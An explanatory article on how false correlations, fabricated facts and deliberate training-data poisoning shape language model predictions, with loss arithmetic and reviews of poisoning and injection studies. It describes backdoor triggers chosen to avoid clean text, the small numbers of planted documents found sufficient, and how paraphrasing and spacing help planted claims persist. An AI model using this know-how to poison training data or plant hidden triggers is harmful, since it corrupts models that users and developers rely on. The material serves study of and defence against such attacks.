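# How false correlations and fabricated information in training data mislead language models

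## How language models learn from text, and what counts as false data

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, mostly copied from the public web. This text includes mistakes, superstitions, half-truths and, occasionally, claims written to change a model's output. Training on false text can lead a model to give false answers. The obvious remedy is more accurate text. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual expectation that clean examples will weaken a false association, or at worst leave it unchanged. Whether that expectation holds depends on how the model learned the association during training.

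### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English a token is usually a whole word, but the German word *Trägheit* takes three tokens in an example from Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. Given the preceding tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. In the textbook's illustration, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

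Training relies on the same kind of prediction. Take the sentence "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis." Many people believe it, and it is false. During training the model receives the first four words and produces probabilities for what comes next. The training program looks up what the text has in that position, "arthritis" (treated here as one token), and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

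loss = −ln p("arthritis" | "Cracking your knuckles causes")

If the model gives "arthritis" a probability of 0.10, the loss is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. At a probability of 0.60, the loss is about 0.51, and at a probability of one, it is zero.

Then comes the gradient update. A model consists of a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, most of which go by the name of weights; the larger models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Calculus gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the training program moves every weight a small step that way:

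new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice, the program averages the loss over a batch of many texts before each step. After an update on a batch that includes the knuckle sentence, the model will normally give "arthritis" a slightly higher probability in that position, which lowers the total probability of the other tokens. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) recorded such changes step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They inserted invented passages into the training text of a half-trained model and tracked the probability of a key phrase from each passage. The probability rose right after an update that included the passage and fell again during updates that did not include it.

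Pretraining, the first and longest stage, repeats this procedure over a large corpus, which for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was more than 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. This second stage is largely what turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

### The text is the standard

In training, the "correct" next word is the one that occurs in the text (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025). The loss therefore compares a prediction with the text, not with the world. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) states that "models compress text, not reality". If the training sentence had read "Cracking your knuckles causes popping", the same arithmetic would have raised the probability of a true statement.

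*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it has high likelihood on the training distribution, meaning that the training text makes it a good prediction. They contrast this with an arithmetic error in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the period, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. Fitting the training text better should remove the arithmetic error but make a popular superstition more likely. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Those models are old now, and later training stages reduce errors of this sort, but the distinction between failing to learn the text and reproducing its falsehoods still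 applies.

False answers do not prove that the training text was false, however. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically that pretraining would produce some errors even on an error-free corpus, because certain facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. Varied answers like these look like guesses. An association learned from false text should tend to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, but this is a rough guide at best, since a model can also guess consistently.

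### Invented facts, misleading patterns and triggers

A fabricated fact is an invented claim written as if it were true. Chang and colleagues used harmless examples, such as a passage about the fortieth government of Mars and the political reforms of its leader, Zorgon. A fact-checker would reject that passage at once. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but not in the world. It can arise even when every sentence is true, so checking each sentence for accuracy would not remove it. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, sentences that begin "The professor said that he" may each be true, but a model trained on enough of them may associate professors only with male pronouns.

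Text can also be false by accident or by design. The knuckle sentence is usually an honest error, repeated by people who believe it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, deliberately planted falsehoods in the training data of their own test models, including the claim that California is larger than Texas. The training loss does not depend on the writer's motive, but planted falsehoods tend to be more consistent, because people who make mistakes often make different ones, whereas somebody who plants a claim can repeat it the same way each time. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, noting that large neural networks tolerate a good deal of random noise but that a minuscule amount of deliberately chosen noise can cause targeted mistakes. An honest error can be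 as consistent as a planted one, as the knuckle belief is, so intent is an imperfect guide to how a model will respond.

Researchers call a training text that contains the false claim or association under study a poisoned example, a term that normally implies someone planted it. They call the remaining texts clean data, although these texts may contain other errors.

Clean data counteracts the claim about Texas. Atlases and encyclopedias on the web give the true areas, and training on each such page pushes the model's prediction the other way. An attacker can avoid this effect by using a trigger, which is a feature of the input, such as a phrase or a name, that marks the poisoned examples, and choosing one that clean text never contains. A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns to produce when the trigger is present and that otherwise stays hidden. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments,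 the trigger was the user name Michael. After fine-tuning on a large mixture of poisoned and clean examples, the model replied in German to most prompts that mentioned Michael, and never did so for other names. No clean example in the fine-tuning set contained the name, so none showed the model an ordinary reply to Michael.

Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks that needed a trigger and one, which they call belief manipulation, that did not. They point out that the version without a trigger can affect any user who asks about the topic. The boundary between the two kinds is not sharp. Text about the fortieth government of Mars needs no trigger, but no other text competes with it either, because nobody else has written about the subject.

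### What the weights hold and what a search fetches

Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they look up web pages when they answer and put the text into the prompt, the input from which the model continues. This can change the answer completely without changing the model. Jurafsky and Martin state that prompting updates no weights, only the context and the temporary activity inside the network.

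A web page that repeats the knuckle claim can affect a chatbot's answers in two ways. If the page was in the pretraining corpus, any effect it had is spread across the model's weights, and deleting the page later does not change the finished model. If the chatbot fetches the page while answering, the claim may appear in today's answer but not tomorrow's, because the page has gone offline or the search engine returns a different one. Readers may be unable to tell these cases apart from the answer alone, so it helps to know whether the system searched the web. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. None had searched the web, so a bad page fetched at that moment cannot explain the errors.

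### From backdoors to web-scale training

Research on planted training data predates chatbots, and Krestnikov traces it back to BadNets, a 2017 paper on backdoors in neural networks. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed that poisoned text need not contain its trigger phrase, so a search for the phrase would not find it. With 50 such examples added to a training set of 67,439, a program that sorts film reviews labelled 49% of negative test sentences about a James Bond film as positive. Another of their attacks made a translation system turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee". This work assumed that an attacker could alter the training set. Carlini and colleagues concluded that it was practical for an outsider to do so, even in collections gathered from the whole web, which nobody can check by hand. Zhang and colleagues trained models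 from scratch with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, and three of their four attacks still had measurable effects after the later training that makes a chatbot. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) objected to measuring poison as a percentage, because they found that 250 documents sufficed at every model size they tried. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would survive the filters that developers apply to web pages before training.

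### Three ways to count the poison

Percentages and document counts measure different things. In an invented corpus of one million documents, 200 are about knuckle cracking. Somebody planted 50 of these to claim that it causes arthritis, and the other 150 are accurate. The poison count is the number of poisoned documents, here 50. The poison rate is the poisoned fraction of all training text, here 50 in a million, or 0.005%. The conditional share is the poisoned fraction of only those texts that concern the same subject or contain the same trigger, here 50 in 200, or 25%.

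Dilution means adding clean data while the poison count stays fixed. Its effect on the other two numbers depends on which clean data is added.

| Corpus | Poison count | Poison rate | Conditional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 50 | 0.005% | 25% |
| With one million more documents on other subjects | 50 | 0.0025% | 25% |
| With 200 more accurate documents on knuckle cracking | 50 | about 0.005% | 12.5% |

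Adding a million documents about gardening and football halves the poison rate but doesn't change the conditional share. Adding 200 accurate documents on the right subject does halve the conditional share, though it barely changes the poison rate. If the 50 planted documents contained a trigger phrase that appeared nowhere else, their conditional share would be 100%, and adding clean text without the phrase could not lower it.

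The poison rate also depends on whether it is measured by document or by token. If the invented corpus holds one billion tokens and each planted document is 200 tokens long, the poison makes up 0.001% of the tokens, a fifth of its rate by document. Graf and colleagues use both units. In their training experiments, they define the token poison rate as the fraction of pretraining tokens drawn from poisoned examples. To estimate how much planted text reaches a corpus, they count documents, and they treat a whole web page as poisoned if it carries a planted comment, which averages 37.5 words.

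Studies differ widely in how much false or poisoned text they use and in how they measure it, and results stated in different measures cannot be compared directly. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents totalling 420,000 tokens, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for their model with 600 million parameters but 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion. In his main experiments, Krestnikov gave each mathematical problem one right and one wrong solution. The conditional share, meaning the false fraction of the texts on the same subject, was therefore one half, far above the poison rates in the other two studies. Converting a rate to a count requires the size of the corpus, and working out the conditional share also requires a count of the clean texts on the same subject.

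## Theory: how the training objective turns repeated falsehoods into predictions

A model that fitted its training text perfectly would repeat the text's errors as often as the text does. This follows from a standard property of cross-entropy loss, which *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states for language models. For every context in the corpus, meaning the text before a prediction, the expected loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows that context in the corpus.

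### The lowest loss reproduces the corpus

Suppose the words "Cracking your knuckles causes" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed 20 times by "arthritis" and 80 times by "popping". Let q be the probability that a model gives to "arthritis", with the rest going to "popping". The average loss at that position is

average loss = −0.2 ln q − 0.8 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, reaches its minimum of 0.50 at q = 0.2, and rises to 0.93 at q = 0.01. So a model that almost ruled out the false continuation would have nearly twice the loss of one that gave it the corpus frequency.

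The general proof splits the average loss into two parts, as *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) does line by line:

average loss = entropy of the corpus + KL divergence between corpus and model

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is. It depends only on the corpus, so no model can lower it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus frequencies. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest only when they match. In the knuckle example, the entropy is 0.50, and a model with q = 0.01 adds a divergence of 0.43. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves the same result directly for counts: the best prediction for an outcome is the number of times it followed the context, divided by the number of times the context occurred.

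Real models only approach this ideal. Saunshi and colleagues give three reasons: training may not find the best weights, the data are finite, and the model may be unable to express the right probabilities. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) quantifies the last limit. A model with k parameters and a vocabulary of ω tokens can exactly match arbitrary next-token probabilities for at most k/(ω − 1) different contexts. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and an assumed vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about four million contexts, far fewer than the trillions of tokens in its corpus, where most long stretches of text occur only once.

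A model therefore cannot store separate frequencies for each context. It has to use the same weights for many contexts, so it learns something closer to the frequencies over groups of similar contexts. This is why a false sentence can affect the answer to a question that nobody has typed before. It also means that the conditional share, which counts texts on a subject, is only a proxy for the frequency that the model learns.

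A model's probabilities cannot exactly match corpus frequencies of zero or one, because the function that turns scores into probabilities never outputs an exact zero. Even a claim that always follows its context in the corpus gets a probability just below one. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) shows that in linear models, when some tokens never follow a context, finite weights always leave the loss slightly above its minimum.

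### The push from a single token

The frequency result describes where training is heading. The gradient describes a single step on the way. Before it produces probabilities, a model computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / sum of exp(z(j)) over all tokens j

If y is the token that actually comes next in the text, the loss is

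loss = −ln p(y) = −z(y) + ln(sum of exp(z(j)))

The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is p(y) − 1 for the observed token y and p(i) for every other token i. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the observed token's score in proportion to 1 − p(y) and lowers every other token's score in proportion to the probability the model gave that token.

We can compare a false token that the model gave a probability of 0.001 with one that it gave 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat all the other tokens as one alternative and assume that training adjusts the scores directly, with a learning rate of 0.5.

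| Probability before | Loss | Gradient on the token's score | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | −0.999 | 0.0027 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.5 | 0.62 |

The surprising falsehood gets twice the push, but its probability rises by less than 0.002, while the familiar one gains 0.12, because the softmax curve is nearly flat close to zero. Repetition closes the gap, and in this toy setting eight steps in a row raise the surprising token's probability from 0.001 to 0.56. Real steps are far smaller, and training on other texts in between partly undoes them.

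When true and false continuations alternate, the pushes balance at the corpus frequency. In the knuckle example, 20% of the occurrences contribute a gradient of p − 1 to the score of "arthritis" and 80% contribute p:

average gradient = 0.2 × (p − 1) + 0.8 × p = p − 0.2

Below a probability of 0.2, training pushes "arthritis" up, and above 0.2 it pushes it down.

### Why a plausible passage has more effect than an odd one

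A false claim usually appears in ordinary prose. Suppose a model already predicts nine tokens of a ten-token sentence at 0.9 and the false one at 0.001. The training push on each token is one minus its predicted probability, so the nine ordinary tokens get 0.1 each, or 0.9 in total, while the false token alone gets 0.999, more than half of the total push. If the other nine tokens were random words, each predicted at 0.001, the false token would still get 0.999, but that would be a tenth of the total.

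Each push is exact, but their sum is only a rough guide because each one acts through different weights and some may cancel. The share can matter in practice because training programs usually limit the overall size of a gradient, as *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) points out. When the total exceeds the limit, the program scales down the whole gradient, including the part from the claim. But a batch contains many other texts, so one odd passage probably has little effect on this scaling.

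The more important step is the one from the passage to a user's question. Inside the model, a context becomes a list of numbers, which researchers call features. Imagine just four, each either 0 or 1: the text is about knuckles, it is about the cause of something, it is a statement, it is a question. Suppose training changes only the last layer of weights, which computes the scores from these features. The score of "arthritis" in a new context then changes by

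change in score = learning rate × (1 − p) × number of active features the two contexts share

The false statement about knuckles has the first three features. With a learning rate of 0.5 and p = 0.001, its score for "arthritis" goes up by about 1.5. The question "What does cracking your knuckles cause?" shares two features with it, so its score goes up by about 1.0. "What causes measles?" shares one and goes up by 0.5, even though the false statement had nothing to do with measles. The score doesn't change for a context that shares no features.

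In a real network every layer changes, and there is a more general formula. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the effect of one training example on another into three factors. The prediction gap is the score gradient from the previous subsection. The similarity term measures how far a change of weights that alters the scores in one context also alters them in the other. The normalisation term turns changes in scores into changes in probabilities, which must still add up to one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes this out for a language model:

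change in log-probabilities ≈ −learning rate × normalisation × similarity × prediction gap

The leftover error is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so the formula is reliable for one small step. Adding up its results over a whole training run is not always accurate, because the similarity term can change as the network learns. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* states that this term stays almost constant in very wide networks with small learning rates. It also cites earlier work by Ren and Sutherland for a weaker claim about language models, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

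The frequency result and the score gradient are proved, and the one-step formula is a proved approximation. The argument that a plausible false passage has a high similarity to the questions people ask is still informal. *COLD-Steer* (2026) gives it some support by arguing that inputs which express the same concept have gradients pointing in similar directions. But that argument concerns sets of inputs chosen to produce one behaviour, and it is meant to explain why a method works, so it isn't a theorem about web text. The proofs in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) are similarly limited. They all use the small-step approximation, and those about the influence of one example on another need an extra assumption about similarity. How strongly a false passage affects related questions therefore has to be measured by experiment.

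### When a misleading cue predicts better than the real one

Often several features of a context help to predict the same token, but only some of them are related to the truth.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify by location. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the training pictures, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those pictures could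 show which of the three rules people intended.

The rules in that example were equally accurate, but false text can make the wrong cue more accurate than the right one. Suppose 100 web articles each describe the evidence on a health claim and end by calling the claim "true" or "false". The verdict agrees with the evidence in 90 articles and is wrong in the other 10. For no good reason, the verdict in 98 of the 100 is "true" if the article quotes a professor and "false" if it doesn't.

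| Number of articles | Evidence matches the verdict | Professor cue matches the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | yes | yes |
| 10 | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |

A model that used only the evidence could reduce its average loss to 0.33, and one that used only the professor cue could reach 0.10. The evidence and the professor cue disagree in 12 articles, and the cue is right in 10 of them. By the frequency result, a model that used both would therefore reach the lowest loss by assigning a probability of 83% to the answer the professor cue indicates whenever the two conflict (assuming that it treats both directions of conflict alike). This happens even if the training method has no flaw, because the irrelevant cue is the better predictor on this data. It becomes a problem only when somebody uses the model on articles where the pattern doesn't hold.

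Simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest cue that works, can make the problem worse. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested it on artificial data in which any one of several cues could solve the task. One cue needed only a straight dividing line, while the others needed more complicated boundaries. When the researchers scrambled the simple cue, the networks fell to chance level. When they scrambled all the complicated ones, performance stayed perfect. Adding more of the complicated cues did not help. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with a single hidden layer. A model can presumably detect that a text quotes a professor much more easily than it can detect whether the text's evidence supports its conclusion,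 so simplicity bias would favour the professor cue even if the two were equally reliable.

Gradient starvation comes from the score gradient. Once a model predicts a token well, the push 1 − p is small, so the model learns little else from that text. In the example, the initial push towards using the evidence is the average of 1 − p over the articles, counted as positive where the evidence matches the verdict and negative where it doesn't. With every prediction at 0.5, this gives (90 − 10) × 0.5 / 100, or 0.40. If the model then learns the professor cue and gives the verdict it suggests a probability of 0.98, the 98 articles that follow the pattern contribute 0.02 each, and the average push towards the evidence drops to 0.035. The model now learns to use the evidence about eleven times more slowly, even though the evidence is as informative as before.

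The name "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which found that frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. It proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that they occur in the same examples. The proof is limited to a network that behaves almost linearly, a task with two classes, and two features. The paper also demonstrates the effect with points on a plane. After a slight shift made the two classes separable by a straight line, a network with 500 hidden units used only the horizontal position. Longer training and several standard remedies didn't change this. Penalizing the size of the network's outputs, rather than its weights,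 restored the curved boundary that the network had learned before the shift.

*Gradient Starvation* notes that this process can also be useful, because when the dominant cue is sound, starvation keeps a network from learning weak accidental patterns. Most of this evidence comes from networks that classify images or artificial points, and these networks differ greatly from a language model with billions of weights. Geirhos and colleagues do mention a language model that seemed to have learned to reason, but it performed at chance once researchers removed superficial correlations from the test data.

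Geirhos and colleagues write that shortcut opportunities "are by no means disappearing" as datasets grow by orders of magnitude. The article example shows why. Doubling the collection from the same sources gives 176, 20 and 4 articles in the three rows, and the professor cue is still right in 20 of the 24 conflicts, or 83%. Adding just 20 articles to the original collection, all with conflicting cues and a verdict that follows the evidence, would lower that to 10 of 32, or 31%.

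### The arithmetic of dilution

If a corpus contains P poisoned texts that state a fabricated fact about a subject and C clean texts on the same subject, the poisoned share of texts on that subject is P / (P + C). With 50 poisoned texts and 200 clean ones, the share is 20%, and it stays at 20% however many texts on other subjects are added to the corpus.

| Change to the corpus | Clean texts | Poisoned texts | Conditional share |
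|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 50 | 20% |
| More clean texts on the subject | 2,000 | 50 | 2.4% |
| More clean texts that never mention the subject | 200 | 50 | 20% |
| Any amount of clean text, for a trigger that never occurs in it | 0 | 50 | 100% |

If all the texts stated the claim or its correction in the same words, these shares would also be the probabilities that give the lowest loss. If the false claim's share were 20%, a chatbot that samples words in proportion to their probabilities would repeat it about one time in five. A chatbot that always picks the most probable word would never repeat it, provided the clean texts agree with each other. The corpus would need 4,950 clean texts on the subject to bring the share down to 1%.

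The jump from 200 to 2,000 clean texts is roughly what happens when a developer collects ten times as much ordinary web text and the subject's share of it stays the same. This growth dilutes the poison unintentionally, provided the poison count stays at 50. That may well be true of a planted claim, but it probably isn't true of a popular misconception, because ten times as much web text will contain about ten times as many repetitions of it, leaving its share unchanged.

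Counting by subject can also hide a much higher share in the contexts that matter. Suppose all 50 poisoned texts are in question-and-answer form, but only 10 of the 200 clean texts are. The false claim then appears in 50 of the 60 question-and-answer texts, or 83%. With ten times as much clean text in the same proportions, its share would be 2.4% for the whole subject but still 33% (50 in 150) among question-and-answer texts. This higher share matters less if the contexts are similar enough for the model to carry over what it learned from clean texts in other forms, such as encyclopedia articles, to answers in a conversation.

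Even a conditional share of 100%, as with a trigger that never occurs in clean text, doesn't guarantee that the model learns the planted response. Training moves the model's predicted probability towards that share, but how close it gets depends on the number of exposures and the size of each training step. A handful of poisoned texts might therefore have hardly any effect.

### How fast overall quality declines

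Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask a broader question: how much worse does a model become on ordinary text as the poison rate goes up? They measure this with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose evenly among 20 tokens. Their measure of damage compares a poisoned model with a clean one of the same design, trained for the same time, and tests both on clean text:

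relative rise = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

They find that the relative rise in perplexity roughly follows a power law, C × ε^a, where ε is the poison rate and C and a are constants fitted to the results. At low poison rates, the rise depends heavily on a. With a poison rate of 1% and C set to 1 for illustration, the rise is 0.01 squared, or 0.01%, if a = 2, and a perplexity of 20 becomes 20.002. If a = 0.5, the rise is the square root of 0.01, or 10%, and the perplexity becomes 22. The exponent also determines how much it helps to remove poisoned data, since cutting the poison rate to a quarter divides the rise by 16 if a = 2 but only by 2 if a = 0.5.

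Halder and colleagues prove that ordinary smooth models should have a = 2. A model with a single weight θ is enough to see why. Let the clean loss be θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and the loss on poisoned text (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1. Training on a mixture with poison rate ε minimises

(1 − ε) × θ²/2 + ε × (θ − 1)²/2

The minimum is at θ = ε, so the poison moves the weight by an amount proportional to the poisoning rate. The clean loss there is ε²/2. It grows with the square of ε because the clean loss curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small move away from that point raises the loss very little. The full proof extends this result to any number of weights. It assumes that the losses are smooth in a strict mathematical sense, that the clean model sits exactly at a minimum, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there.

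Their training runs did not behave like this. They trained language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text, inserting poisoned conversations in which a trigger led to either random characters or French text. They kept all the clean documents and controlled the poison rate by token. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with training time and model size. At the end of the planned training, larger models had larger exponents. That comparison isn't entirely clean, because training time also affects the exponent, and the largest model's listed training budget of 39.9 billion tokens is about twice what the paper's formula gives.

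The explanation they propose is that the data are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme examples are rare but still common enough to matter. In such data, useful information is spread over many unusual cases. Suppose a learning procedure limits the influence of any single example to some threshold. A high threshold keeps more of the information in rare clean examples but also gives poisoned examples more influence. If the clean error falls as the threshold to the power −β and the influence of poison grows as the threshold to the power γ, the two balance at a threshold that depends on the poison rate, and the damage then has the exponent

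a = 2β / (β + γ)

For example, when β = 2 and γ = 1, a is 4/3. As β grows, the extremes matter less and a returns toward 2.

To check this mechanism, Halder and colleagues built a simplified regression problem that they could solve exactly. It has many quantities to estimate, and each training example gives information about only one of them. The exponent depends on how much clean data there is for each quantity. When each has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned example can overwhelm them, so the estimates for a small fraction of the quantities go badly wrong. When each has plenty, the poison is spread thinly and clean examples outweigh it everywhere. For one setting of the tail, the exponent is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. At a poison rate of 1%, again with C set to 1, these exponents give 10% and 1%. This loosely resembles the contrast between an obscure subject and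 one with thousands of accurate pages, although the regression problem contains no language.

The account is more tentative for real language models. Halder and colleagues suggest that training time acts as the threshold. A model trained for longer would learn rarer patterns in clean text, but the poison would also have more time to build up. Different effects would dominate in small and large models, so the exponent would start near 1 in both, then fall in small models and rise in large ones. They found signs of the necessary heavy tail in one model with 168 million parameters. But they have to assume that their training runs were about the right length for the effect to appear, and they say the law may not extend to very low poison rates. They used higher rates than studies of targeted attacks do, so extrapolating their curves to a few hundred documents in a web-scale corpus would be risky.

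Perplexity on clean text is also a poor measure of whether a model has learned one particular false claim. Suppose the model once gave the correct word in a sentence about knuckles a probability of 0.8 and now gives it 0.001, and that one token in a million depends on this fact. The loss on that token rises by about 6.7, but the average loss rises by only 0.0000067, and perplexity by about 0.0007%. The model would be wrong nearly every time it was asked about knuckles, but a test of its general quality would not detect the error.

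## Injection experiments: what one false passage does to a model

Injection experiments measure how strongly a false passage affects a model's answers to related questions. Researchers write a passage that cannot already be in the training data, add it at a known point in training, and compare the model's probabilities before and after. Many of these passages describe invented people or governments, so the model could not have learned the answer from anything else in the corpus.

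### A jump and a slow decay

Chang and colleagues experimented on OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish partly trained versions and the exact order of the training text. They could therefore resume pretraining from a saved version and change almost nothing except the added passages. They used models with one billion and seven billion parameters, saved after training on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

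GPT-4 wrote the 120 passages. Forty of them appeared in the training text once. Another forty appeared ten times, word for word, 100 training steps apart. The remaining forty followed the same schedule but were paraphrased differently each time. Training then continued for 1,500 steps without any of the passages.

Each passage had 15 probes, for a total of 1,800. A probe is a sentence with its last phrase missing, and the experiment measured the log-probability that the model gave to the missing phrase. Five probes copied sentences from the passage, five reworded those sentences, and five required the model to combine facts from several sentences. One probe of the third type left out the name of the treaty that resulted from the Martian government's diplomacy with Jupiter's moons.

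After each exposure, the log-probability of the missing phrases took several steps to peak, because the training program carries part of each update into later ones. It then fell, but not all the way back before the next exposure, so the gains added up. The log-probability rose most for sentences copied from the passage, less for reworded ones, and least for probes that required combining facts.

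Exposure to a passage had a larger effect on the seven-billion-parameter model than on the smaller one. The amount of text a model had already seen made no clear difference to this effect, even when the researchers gave all three saved versions the same learning rate. A false passage late in pretraining therefore seems to have about the same immediate effect as an early one, though the effect of the early one has more time to fade.

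To describe the fading, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the gain was left:

retained share = (log-probability now − log-probability before the first exposure) / (log-probability at the last peak − log-probability before the first exposure)

The share of the original gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak. For exact copies in the seven-billion-parameter model saved at 500 billion tokens, each tenfold increase in steps, such as from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000, removed about a quarter of the original gain.

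Chang and colleagues fitted a straight line against the logarithm of time, which is not quite a power law, though they call it one. Their line reaches zero at a definite point, whereas a power law approaches zero without reaching it. This difference matters for claims that appear only rarely.

### When a rare claim fails to accumulate

In the same model, the line for exact copies reaches zero about 100 billion tokens after the last exposure. If the next copy comes later than that, the model has kept nothing from the previous one. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures beyond which a model never learns a fact, however long training lasts. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a claim spread evenly through the text would need more than about 150 appearances to keep the interval below that threshold. If the claim appeared only 50 times, the model would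 lose what it gained from each appearance before the next one and retain nothing at the end of training.

The threshold is an extrapolation. The researchers followed the decay for 1,500 steps, or about six billion tokens, and the line reaches zero roughly sixteen times further on. If the decay flattens before then, as a true power law would, rare claims could still build up slowly. Chang and colleagues note that the real threshold may differ from their estimate and probably varies by fact, for instance with the number of related facts in the corpus. They measured only log-probabilities, so the experiment does not show when a model would start stating the claim in its answers.

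If the estimate is roughly right, the spacing of false texts matters as well as their number. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough in their experiments. In the training text of their largest model, those documents were only about a billion tokens apart on average, so the result is compatible with a threshold of 100 billion tokens.

The estimate depends heavily on batch size. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure had a larger effect, presumably because the passage made up more of the update. But the gain also faded sooner, and for exact copies it was now estimated to reach zero after about three billion tokens.

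### Why varied wording makes a claim usable

Exact copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases in this experiment, but their gains faded faster, and by the end of the run the two were about level. After training on paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on copied ones, whereas after exact copies it did noticeably better on the copied ones.

Even the reworded probes resemble the passage, whereas a user is more likely to ask a question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model could answer questions about facts that its training data contained only in biographies. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested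 them with questions about the other half.

A model trained on one biography per person learned to continue the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Training a larger model with 1,350 passes through the text did not solve the problem. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, but only to 41% when just the wording differed.

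To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal activity at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time or less until just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model had tied the employer to all the text before it, including details such as the birth date and the university. A question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains none of those details. When the model had been trained on five varied and reordered biographies per person, the classifier could predict the employer almost perfectly as soon as the person's name had appeared. The name is the one cue that all the versions share when their wording and order change.

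A false claim that spreads by copying may therefore be easy for a model to recite but hard for it to apply, while one that many people retell in their own words is more likely to appear in answers. Developers also remove duplicates from most recent corpora before training, which tends to eliminate copies but would leave most retellings of a popular misconception.

The 9.7% figure probably understates what a single false page could do to a commercial model. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on varied biographies for only some of the people, and accuracy rose significantly for the others too. Web text contains many differently worded accounts of well-known people, so a model trained on it may already have learned to attach facts to names.

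### Leakage into other answers

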